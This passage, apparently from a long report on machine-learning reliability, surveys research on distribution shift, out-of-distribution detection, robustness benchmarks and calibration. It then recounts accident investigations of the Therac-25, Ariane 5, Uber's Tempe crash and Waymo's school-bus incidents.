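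The network turns these scores into percentages with a function called softmax. With two classes, the confidence depends only on the lead *s* of one class's score over the other's, and equals 1/(1 + e^−*s*). A lead of 2 gives 88 percent. If the lead grows in proportion to distance, moving five times as far in the same direction raises it to 10 and the confidence to 99.995 percent. The increase reflects only how far out the input is. A vibration monitor could receive such inputs if a new sensor reported in millimetres instead of centimetres, making every reading ten times as large.

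A common way to make a network less confident is to divide all its scores by a constant. Dividing by 5 would lower the confidence for the example to 88 percent, but an input five times further out would again get 99.995 percent. Hein and colleagues conclude that no such adjustment can solve the problem without changing the network's design. They contrast ReLU networks with an older type, the radial basis function network, which computes its scores from an input's similarity to stored examples. Far from all the stored examples, every similarity approaches zero, so with two classes the confidence falls to about 50 percent.

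The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel brightness is bounded, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, although the same team found that ordinary image networks can also give high confidence on noise. The theorem also considers only distance from the training data, and an input can be close to that data yet unfamiliar in an important way.

### Different models with the same score

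Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus warned that two networks can agree on every training case and still differ on new ones. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models that do about equally well on test cases from the training distribution.

A small example shows how this can produce a shortcut. A factory trains a program to find cracked bolts in photographs. The program receives a crack signal, which is +1 for a cracked bolt and −1 for a sound one, and a tray signal, which is +3 for a blue tray and −3 for a white one. The tray signal is stronger because the tray fills more of the picture. In the training photographs, every cracked bolt happens to lie on a blue tray and every sound one on a white tray. The program multiplies each signal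 by a weight, adds the results and reports a crack if the total is positive. Training adjusts the weights until the total is +1 for cracked bolts and −1 for sound ones.

Infinitely many pairs of weights achieve this. The standard training method, gradient descent, changes each weight in proportion to the strength of its signal. If both weights start at zero, it ends with 0.1 on the crack and 0.3 on the tray, so the tray supplies nine-tenths of the total. If the factory then switches to white trays, a cracked bolt scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 and the program passes it as sound. If the weights instead start at 2 and 0, they end at 1.9 and −0.3, and the program also detects every crack on white trays. Both programs would get a perfect score on 10,000 photographs of the old kind.

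A single training photograph of a cracked bolt on a white tray would have forced the weights to 1 and 0. Some shortcuts are harder to remove. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, which may have drawn on information that wasn't in the picture. The most accurate model for those pictures therefore had to use the marks, and more pictures of the same kind would not have removed the shortcut.

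Underspecification also affects much simpler models. Early in an epidemic, the number of infections grows at a rate of β − 1/*D*, where β is how many people each infected person infects per day and *D* is now how many days an infection lasts. Forecasters can estimate only that difference from early case counts. With β = 0.5 and *D* = 4, or with β = 0.3 and *D* = 20, the rate is 0.25 and the early curves are the same. But in the standard model of an epidemic, about 15 percent of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, and about 53 percent in the second. To tell such cases apart, forecasters use outside knowledge, such as medical data on how long patients stay infectious.

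D'Amour and colleagues looked for the effect in real networks by training 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The standard deviation of the copies' accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on the ordinary test and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions of the same images. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary test was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated images. The researchers also trained ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease. Two had nearly identical calibration on the four types of camera in the training data but clearly different calibration on a fifth.

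The random numbers account for only part of the failures after a shift. All 50 image classifiers lost most of their accuracy on the pixelated pictures, and the spread in their accuracy only doubled on photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings.

### Learning to recognise unfamiliar inputs

Many engineers add a detector that flags out-of-distribution inputs. The detector has to learn from familiar examples alone, because the unfamiliar ones have not appeared yet. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied when this is possible in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*. They call detection learnable if some method, given enough examples, gets arbitrarily close to the performance of the best available detector for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs in a given collection.

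If the collection includes every possible combination, detection is not learnable, because some inputs could belong to either group. Suppose a detector has been trained only on missile echoes, and some missile echoes look exactly like some satellite echoes. Whether the detector should flag such an echo depends on how common satellites are, which it cannot learn from its training data.

Detecting abnormal inputs can be impossible even when they never overlap with normal ones. Fang and colleagues proved this under certain technical conditions. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, then proved it with no restriction on the rules a detector may use, which disproved a conjecture in the earlier paper. Any finite set of examples has gaps, and an input that falls in one may be abnormal or a normal case that hasn't come up before.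 The examples alone are not enough to determine which.

A further assumption can let a detector safely accept inputs that fall between its examples. Suppose that an engine's normal temperatures run from 60 to 90 degrees, and that abnormal readings always differ from every normal one by more than 5 degrees. The detector is given the 5-degree margin but not the normal range. From normal readings of 62, 70 and 88, it can safely accept anything within 5 degrees of one of them. It would raise a false alarm at 79, but another normal example at 78 would prevent that. Garov and Chaudhuri show that a detector of this kind never accepts an abnormal input, and that its false alarms become rarer with more examples. They obtain similar results if the normal or the abnormal inputs are spread smoothly enough.

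Fang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about inputs that are far apart, such as handwritten digits and photographs of textures. They think detection may not be learnable when the two groups have similar content or style. They also show that a large enough network of a standard type can learn to separate non-overlapping groups only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but that helps little because a 28-by-28-pixel grey image with 256 brightness levels can take about 10^1888 forms, and no training set could cover more than a tiny fraction of them. They advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

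The minimum distance is a design assumption about inputs that nobody has seen, and it depends on what the system measures. At Thule the moon's radar echoes probably appeared at a false range, so a detector that checked only range could have accepted them, while one that checked angle and speed might have flagged them.

### What a monitor can infer without labels

After a system goes into use, engineers can also monitor its inputs and predictions as a whole, but they often get the right answers months later or not at all. Importance weighting estimates the current error rate from old cases with known answers, giving more weight to the kinds that have become more common. If a model has an error rate of 30 percent in snow and 2 percent elsewhere, and snow now makes up a fifth of its cases, the estimate is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 2 = 7.6 percent. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*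 (2026) notes that such methods commonly assume that P(*y* given *x*) has not changed. The method also needs some old cases with snow, because it can only reweight existing examples.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use disagreement between models to separate harmful shifts from harmless ones. Their program generates many variants of a model that all fit the training data, and records the largest disagreement between any variant and the original on familiar inputs. Once the model is in use, the program repeats the measurement on each new batch and raises an alarm if the disagreement is unusually high. This makes use of underspecification, because the variants tend to disagree where the training data left the answer open. The researchers prove that the method detects harmful shifts and ignores harmless ones, but only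 under assumptions about the shift and the right answers. It would miss the new user's newsletters, since the mail is the same and the variants would agree as much as before.

*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) proves a limit on what engineers can check before any shift occurs. It compares a reliable model with a copy that has a large added weight on an input that is always zero in the test data. The two models give identical answers on every test case, so they have the same accuracy, calibration and confidence. No check based only on the test inputs, the right answers and the models' predictions can do better than chance at telling them apart. When the input becomes active in use, the altered copy starts to fail. In a constructed example, its accuracy fell from 82 to 41 percent.

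Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that certification must also examine how a model reaches its answers, for example by inspecting its weights, which would reveal the extra weight in this case. However, their measure compares a model with a reference accepted as sound, and many systems have no such reference. The theorem doesn't cover monitors that see the inputs after the shift. Such a monitor could detect that an input that was always zero has become nonzero.

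### Worst cases and typical cases

Most of these negative results show that every method fails in at least one situation. They don't give the probability of meeting that situation. Srivastava's bound, for example, concerns the worse of two possible cars. If 99 out of 100 earlier cars that passed the same test had also handled snow, a buyer would have good reason to expect the next one to do so, but the bound doesn't depend on such a record.

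Garov and Chaudhuri began from such a mismatch, since detectors work reasonably well on many benchmarks although the theory was highly pessimistic. They suggest that real data may have helpful properties, such as a clear gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and that the cases met in practice may be average ones rather than the worst, but they leave the question open. Fang (2024) likewise observes in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extended version of the earlier work, that some conditions of the impossibility theorems may not hold in practice. If benchmarks are easier than real use, though, good results on them would not carry over.

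Shakhovska and colleagues say their altered model proves that such cases exist, but they do not claim that typical models contain a hidden weight. They also built a monitor that uses only unlabelled inputs, and tested it on a model that predicted which Reddit posts about climate would attract the most engagement. The monitor's readings had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the model's later errors, up to six years ahead. A worst-case theorem would not have predicted such a good result, but the test covered only one task and one kind of text. The correlation also shows only that the monitor ranked periods by error in roughly the right order, and does not show that it could estimate the size of the error.

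## Laboratory tests of image and data classifiers on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers measure how badly an ordinary classifier does when its inputs change, because worst-case theorems don't show this. They change one thing about a trained model's inputs and compare its accuracy before and after. Some also check whether the model's stated confidence falls with its accuracy. Many of these experiments use ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, because many research groups have trained models on it.

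### A second ImageNet test set

One of the smallest changes to a test is to collect new photographs in the same way as the old ones. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, searched the photo site Flickr for pictures from about the same years as ImageNet's. Paid online workers viewed these in grids of 48 and ticked the ones that belonged to a given category. The researchers then chose ten pictures per category so that the shares of workers who had ticked them roughly matched those for the original test pictures.

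Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points on the new test. The best model on the old test dropped from 82.9 to 72.2 percent, and AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the deep learning boom, dropped from 56.5 to 44.0 percent. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

Recht and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the choice of pictures. When they took the ten pictures per category that the most workers had ticked, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test, so two sets of correctly labelled photographs from the same pool gave scores 14 points apart. The drop doesn't seem to come from models fitting the old test pictures too closely after almost ten years of tuning against them. If it did, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost slightly less than the older ones.

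Part of the drop may come from the matching itself. About ten workers judged each picture, so the share who ticked it is a rough measure, and some of the many weak candidates on Flickr would have reached the required share by luck. The new pictures may therefore have been less clear than they seemed. But people did about equally well on old and new pictures from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images that the team re-created in a similar way, so at least there the new pictures were harder only for the models.

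### Corrupted pictures and odd positions

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a collection of the original ImageNet test pictures with 15 kinds of damage, including blur, snow, fog and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity.

They scored models on their error rate on damaged pictures and on how much accuracy they lost because of the damage. Suppose that fog raises an old network's error rate from 40 to 80 percent and a newer network's from 20 to 60. The newer one makes fewer errors in fog, but both lost 40 points. ResNet-50, a later and much more accurate network than AlexNet, showed clear progress on the first measure, with an error rate on damaged pictures that was on average 77 percent of AlexNet's. It showed none on the second, because its loss of accuracy was about 5 percent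 larger than AlexNet's. Some larger networks did better on both measures. The best of these, ResNeXt-101, lost about a fifth less accuracy than AlexNet.

Slight changes to a picture could alter a model's answer. Enlarging or shrinking a picture in small steps made ResNet-18, a smaller network, change its answer between neighbouring steps 15.6 percent of the time.

*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) uses sharp pictures of objects in unusual places and positions. People rarely post photographs of a chair lying on its side in a bathroom, so models trained on posted photographs have few such examples in their training data. The team paid nearly 6,000 people to photograph household objects at home. An app gave each person random instructions for which room to use, how to turn the object and where to hold the camera. The team kept 50,000 pictures after checking them.

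Models trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet's pictures of the 113 kinds of object that both collections include. Accuracy differed by about 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 20 between the best and worst rotations and 15 between the best and worst camera angles. On pictures taken only in favourable conditions, accuracy mostly returned to its usual level. Retraining the last layer of one network on ObjectNet pictures recovered only part of the loss, raising accuracy from 29 percent to 45 with 16 pictures per category and to 50 with 64.

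Seven people scored about 95 percent, but comparing them with the models is somewhat unfair because the people were saying which objects were present, while the models had to name the one object the photographer had in mind. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) describes a test in which the models saw only the part of the picture that contained the object. Accuracy on bananas rose from 27 to 70 percent, though overall the models still did much worse than on ImageNet.

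### Shifts from real use

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) brings together ten datasets in which the inputs change as they do in practice, such as when they come from a new hospital or a later year. Damaged pictures and sideways chairs, by contrast, are artificial changes. Five of the ten datasets appear below.

| Task | What changes | Familiar score (%) | Unfamiliar score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
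| Find tumours in tissue slides | Hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Find heads of wheat in photographs | Continent | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Identify land use from satellite pictures (worst region) | Year | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Detect toxic online comments | From all comments to the worst-served demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| Complete computer code | Software project | 75.4 | 67.9 |

A model may score lower in a new place because the cases there are harder, rather than because the place has changed. The wheat model learned from European fields and was tested on pictures from North America, where the plants might grow closer together and be harder to count. Koh and colleagues therefore trained a second model on a mixture that included North American pictures, and tested both models on the same fields. The second model's 63.3 percent is the familiar score in the table, so the gap of almost 14 points comes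 from the missing training data. They could not do this for every task, including the tumour task, where the two scores come from different slides.

The team also tried three training methods designed to cope with such shifts. In detecting toxic comments, the best method raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 56 to 70 percent. On the other tasks, the methods improved performance little or not at all, and sometimes made it considerably worse.

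These figures may not be typical losses, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets that showed a large drop. They left out several in which a real-world change did little harm, including one on recognising objects from cars in different locations and one on judging restaurant reviews written by different users.

### Confidence after a shift

A drop in accuracy would matter less if the model's confidence fell with it, since users could then ignore low-confidence answers. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) tested whether confidence falls in this way on images, text and records of ad clicks.

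They measured calibration by grouping predictions with similar stated confidence and finding the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by group size. For example, if a model gives 60 answers with 90 percent confidence and gets 45 right, the gap is 15 points. If it also gives 40 answers with 60 percent confidence and gets 24 right, the gap for that group is zero. The calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 points.

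For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, the median calibration error over 80 combinations of image damage and severity was 12.7 points, and in the worst quarter of them the error was at least 28.8 points. Dividing the network's scores by a constant, chosen to make confidence match accuracy on familiar cases, lowered the median to 4.9 points, but the error in the worst quarter was still at least 18 points. On the advertising data, where the researchers simulated change by randomly replacing entries such as category codes, the same correction raised the median error from 9.7 to 11.3 points.

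Averaging ten separately trained networks usually worked better, but every method's confidence became less reliable as the inputs shifted further from the training data. Most of the methods also gave confident answers when a model trained to read digits received pictures that were not digits. Hein and colleagues had proved that such confidence must appear on inputs very far from the training data, but these pictures were ordinary small images.

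### Accuracy on the line

Recht and colleagues had noticed that a model's score on the old ImageNet test almost determined its score on the new one. They suggested a simple explanation, in which each model has a skill and each picture a difficulty. In the simplest version, all pictures in a test are equally hard, and

accuracy = Φ(skill − difficulty)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a proportion between 0 and 1. On a test of difficulty 0, models with skills of 1 and 2 get 84 and 98 percent right. On a test of difficulty 0.5 they get 69 and 93 percent. If we undo Φ, both models have dropped by exactly 0.5, so on a graph of new scores against old ones, in these units, all models lie on one straight line.

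In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for such lines using more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks. They measured the fit with R², which is 1 if all the points lie exactly on the line. R² was 0.997 for a re-created CIFAR-10 test and 0.984 for the satellite pictures in WILDS. Training for longer or on more pictures of the same kind moved a model only along the line.

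The bound of Ben-David and colleagues in the last section allows a wide range of errors after a shift. The results here were much more orderly, with the new accuracy clearly lower than the old and easy to predict from it.

The tumour slides were an exception. Models that were 95 percent accurate on slides from familiar hospitals scored between about 50 percent (no better than guessing) and 95 percent on slides from a new hospital. The line also fit poorly when Miller and colleagues added independent noise to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 pictures, with an R² of 0.44, but it fit well when the noise varied across the picture in the same pattern as real images do, with an R² of 0.93. Their mathematical model accounts for this difference, but they have no general way to predict which shifts will produce a line.

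The finding gives engineers a good reason to prefer a clearly more accurate model, but it is less useful for choosing between models with nearly equal scores. Gaps like those D'Amour and colleagues found between copies of one network are easy to miss on a graph that runs from 20 to 80 percent. Finding the line also requires testing several models on labelled examples from the new setting.

### Models trained on pictures from the web

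Most of these experiments used models trained on ImageNet or smaller collections. Around 2021, researchers began to train models on hundreds of millions of pictures and captions from the web. CLIP, an early model of this kind from OpenAI, did far better than ImageNet models on many of the tests with unfamiliar pictures. It might have learned to generalise, or its training data might have included pictures like those in the tests.

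Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tested the second explanation in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023). They removed the training pictures that resembled the test pictures more closely than ImageNet's own pictures do, then retrained the model. The retrained model lost little accuracy and still did far better than ImageNet models with the same score on the ordinary test. Close matches between training and test pictures therefore cannot account for most of the gain.

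However, removing the closest matches may leave many blurred or grainy pictures of other things. Li, Klein and colleagues (*LAION-C*, 2025) searched LAION, a huge public collection of web pictures, and easily found examples of the kinds of damage in ImageNet-C. A blurred photograph is therefore no longer out-of-distribution for a model trained on LAION. They invented six distortions they thought were too strange to be common on the web. One rebuilds a photograph from hundreds of tiny unrelated pictures, and another covers it with stickers cut from other images.

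The study tested 58 vision models on these pictures, and the chatbots GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both now several generations old, on a sample of them. For comparison, 19 students saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and had to choose among 16 categories. The best models did about as well as the best person on three of the distortions and much better on the other three, including the stickers. A few years earlier, people had easily beaten models on tests of this kind. Since the models had probably never seen these distortions, the results are good evidence that they had learned to generalise.

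Doing as well as people is different from being unaffected. One large network trained on LAION got 99.8 percent right on undamaged pictures, 45 percent on the mosaics and 25 percent on the stickers. When the researchers trained it on the distortions themselves, it reached 81 and 67 percent, so the pictures still contained information that it had been unable to use. (The team made the strongest distortions nearly impossible on purpose, which lowers all these averages.)

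The models and the students also tended to fail on different pictures. Li and colleagues measured how far the two groups' mistakes coincided, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, and found values between 0 and 0.4. They think the models use clues that people ignore, probably including the background. A picture that looks easy to someone relying on such a model may therefore not be easy for the model.

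Researchers still disagree in practice about what counts as unfamiliar. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) compares the errors of 31 models with people's errors on 14 sets of distorted pictures, and treats noise and low contrast as out-of-distribution. That is reasonable for the models trained only on ImageNet, but the comparison also includes versions of CLIP, which was trained on pictures from the web, where noisy pictures are common.

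### Network attacks and malware

Computer attacks change faster than pictures of chairs do. The US Air Force asked the research organisation RAND what AI could not do in warfare. One of the resulting studies, *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues, 2024), examined data used to train systems that detect network intrusions and malicious programs. It found distribution shift in standard datasets for both tasks and concluded that the age of the data matters as well as its quality. Discarding old examples, however, leaves engineers with fewer to train on.

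The study recommends dividing the data into segments to see how quickly it loses its value. For example, researchers could train a detector on January's traffic and test it on each later month. If accuracy fell from 98 percent to 96 in February and 94 in March, and users needed at least 90, the detector would have a shelf life of about four months before it needed complete retraining. This assumes a steady decline, but a new kind of attack could suddenly push accuracy below 90 percent.

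The study also recommends standard statistical checks such as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares two sets of measurements by finding the largest gap between their cumulative shares. If 60 percent of last year's connections lasted under a second but 35 percent of this year's did, the largest gap is at least 25 percentage points. Like other checks that need no labels, the test can miss concept shift.

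Attackers can also adapt to the detector. In Miller and colleagues' mathematical model, the straight-line relationship between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar inputs depends on the shift in inputs being independent of the classifiers tested. It can disappear if an adversary who knows the classifiers chooses the shift. A malware writer can test a program on a commercial detector and change it until it passes, so a high score on last year's malware may be a poor guide to performance on next year's.

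### Shifts that nobody thought of

In each of these experiments, someone thought of the change or already had data that contained it. ObjectNet varied room, rotation and camera angle, but left out objects that were too large to move or unsafe to handle. Tests like these can miss inputs that nobody anticipated, as similar tests of the Thule radar would probably have missed the moon.

Protection against one shift often does not carry over to another. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur was not enough for models to cope with other types. Li and colleagues mention training methods that seemed to make models more robust, but worked only because they added distortions similar to those in ImageNet-C. Koh and colleagues cite a method that improved results on a standard set of photographs but consistently worsened them on satellite pictures.

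The LAION-C results are more encouraging. The best models coped fairly well with distortions they had not been trained to handle, so broad training data probably gives some protection against unfamiliar inputs. But even the strangest images showed something from one of 16 familiar categories, such as a cat or a boat, and the model only had to choose among them.

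## Accident investigations, from radiation machines to driverless taxis

Accident investigators, unlike researchers who plan a test, start from a failure that surprised the designers and work back to the assumption behind it. They have traced the failures of a radiation machine, a rocket and a self-driving car to a single variable or to what happened in a fraction of a second.

### The Therac-25

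Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with electrons or X-rays. Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven machines, and six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and government records in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

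In electron treatment, magnets spread out a fairly weak beam. X-ray treatment needed a beam about 100 times as strong, because a filter absorbed much of it before it reached the patient. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient could receive an enormous dose. An older model, the Therac-20, guarded against this with independent circuits and mechanical locks. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead.

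The company's March 1983 safety analysis reflected this trust. It stated that testing had reduced programming errors and that the analysis excluded any that remained. It also put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion, without justifying the number.

On 21 March 1986 an experienced operator in Tyler, Texas, was preparing a man for electron treatment. Most patients needed X-rays, so she typed "x" out of habit, noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up and changed the letter to "e". She then pressed the return key several times to keep the other settings, completing the correction in less than eight seconds, and turned on the beam.

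The program ran several tasks at once. One task moved the turntable to match the chosen mode. Another looked up the beam settings for that mode and then set a group of magnets, which took about eight seconds. This second task was supposed to check for corrections during that time, but it stopped after the first magnet because it switched off the flag that enabled the check. If the operator then changed the mode from X-ray to electron and finished within the eight seconds, the turntable moved to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings, and the screen showed the corrected prescription. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which task finishes first.

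The timing was safe only if nobody corrected a prescription that quickly. AECL had made quick corrections more likely by letting users copy settings with the return key, after early users complained that typing in a treatment took too long. It is hard to tell whether the fault was a bug or a broken assumption, because AECL seems to have written down very little about what the program was supposed to do. A reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) complained about this.

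A man being treated with a Therac-25 radiation machine was prescribed 180 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. Later simulations suggested that he received between 16,500 and 25,000 in less than a second. The screen showed a dose far below the prescribed one and "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. Therac-25s often stopped for harmless reasons (one clinic had about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days), so operators were used to pressing "P" to proceed. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged that day and the intercom was broken. She pressed "P", and the beam hit him again as he was getting up to find help. He died five months later.

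The operator hardly relied on the machine too much, since almost nothing within her reach showed that the dose was wrong, although with working monitors she would have known that the patient was in trouble. AECL had more reason to suspect the machine. In June 1985 a patient in Georgia suffered a severe burn, and the hospital's physicist asked whether the machine could fire an electron beam without spreading it. The company's engineers said it could not. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, that July, AECL blamed a switch, although it could not make the switch fail in tests. It then modified the switch and claimed that safety had improved at least 100,000-fold. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed burns that December, the hospital staff did not believe the machine was at fault, and their physicist later gave AECL's figure as a reason.

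AECL's engineers spent a day testing the Tyler machine after the first accident there and found nothing. On 11 April the same operator made the same quick correction, and a second man received a fatal dose. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could reproduce the malfunction, and found that it depended on typing speed. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster. The company then told hospitals to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape over the contacts.

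The Therac-20 had protective hardware that the Therac-25 lacked. At the University of Chicago, its fuses and circuit breakers tripped as often as three times a week whenever a new class of students started practising on it. Frank Borger, a physicist there, traced this to unusual editing sequences and found the same software error as in the Therac-25. The error was only a nuisance in Chicago because the protective circuits kept the beam from turning on.

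In January 1987 another patient in Yakima received an overdose because of a different software error. The program checked the turntable's position only when a counter was not zero. The counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. Leveson and Turner conclude that fixing individual bugs does not make a system safe. AECL's eventual changes included a circuit that could shut off the beam without the software.

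### Ariane 5

A number too large for its place in memory also destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket. On 4 June 1996 it veered off course about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), identifies the instruction that failed.

The units that measured Ariane 5's position and movement ran software from its predecessor, Ariane 4. One routine aligned each unit before launch. It had no use after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds because of an Ariane 4 requirement. It converted a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit whole number, which cannot exceed 32,767. The value had stayed well below that limit on Ariane 4's flight path, but it exceeded the limit on Ariane 5, which gained horizontal speed much faster.

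The specification required a unit to shut down after any such error. The backup unit ran the same software on nearly the same measurements and had already failed a fraction of a second earlier. The main unit then sent a diagnostic message, which the on-board computer read as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, the rocket turned sharply into the airflow, and its boosters began to tear away.

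The unit had detected and reported its own error, so this part of the failure was not silent, but the on-board computer had no way to interpret the report. The backup did not help because it protected only against a broken part. *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary of the findings, lists the simultaneous failure of both units among the events that led to the loss.

The board blames "specification and design errors" in the units' software, in a passage that This Day in Aviation reproduces. The program met its specification, which was wrong for the new rocket, so Ariane 5 is a clearer case of a broken assumption than the Therac-25. Engineers had once examined that assumption. They had identified seven conversions that might fail in this way and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to save computing time, because they believed physical limits or a wide safety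 margin would keep the values small. That was true of Ariane 4. Later the project's partners agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification, and nobody tested the unit on a simulation of it.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental driving software killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was not at a crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, recovered the software's log. The table is based on the technical account in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

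| Seconds before impact | Label given to Herzberg | Where the software expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Nowhere (stationary) |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately nowhere and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
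| 1.5 | Other | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane |

The sensors detected her when the car was about 110 metres away, which left plenty of room to stop, but the software failed to predict where she would go. It projected an object's path partly from its label, so a vehicle in the next lane was projected to continue along that lane, and anything labelled "other" was treated as stationary. Each time the label changed, the software also stopped using the object's earlier positions, so it kept discarding the evidence that she was moving steadily towards the car's lane.

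Fortune (2019) quotes the NTSB's finding that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians." Smart Cities Dive includes "pedestrian" among the labels the software gave the woman, but Bus and Motorcoach News quotes the NTSB as saying that the software "never accurately classified her as a pedestrian".

The software did nothing for one second after it recognised the danger. Uber had added this delay because the car often braked for false alarms. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the hardest braking the design allowed could no longer prevent the collision, and in that situation the design called only for a warning sound and gradual slowing. The car was still moving at about 40 miles an hour. By a rough calculation, hard braking from the moment of recognition would have slowed it to below 20.

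The design left such emergencies to the safety driver, who was looking down towards a phone and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. Uber also kept the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking switched off while its own software was driving, so the car, like the Therac-25, had no independent safeguard.

Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun to brake more than four seconds before the impact. This shows the task was feasible with the same sensor data. It is weaker evidence that the software would handle the next unusual pedestrian, because the engineers already knew which case they had to fix.

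### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around its front and along its other side while students were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, opened an investigation in October. In the opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week and inferred that other such incidents had probably occurred.

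Waymo gave the most detailed explanation in its recall notice, which NHTSA published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had long included a feature that kept the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 Waymo released a new method of predicting what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drove the car on to clear the road.

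The feature relied on the assumption that a bus with a car in its way needs the car to move. That holds for a city bus trying to pull out, but a school bus with its stop arm out needs traffic to stay where it is. School buses had not changed, but the new predictions triggered the old feature in a situation where it had previously done no harm. Testing the predictions or the feature alone could easily have missed the problem.

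Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The Austin school district in Texas had counted 19 incidents. According to The Robot Report, the district said that five came after Waymo had assured it of a software fix, and that a student was still in the road during one. The district asked Waymo to stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused because it believed its fixes were sufficient.

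In a later incident, a person made the decisive mistake. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary NTSB report, describes an empty Waymo car that was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up students in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The software had referred an uncertain case to a human, as many safety proposals recommend. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

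On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the 2025 remedy had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) adds that Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

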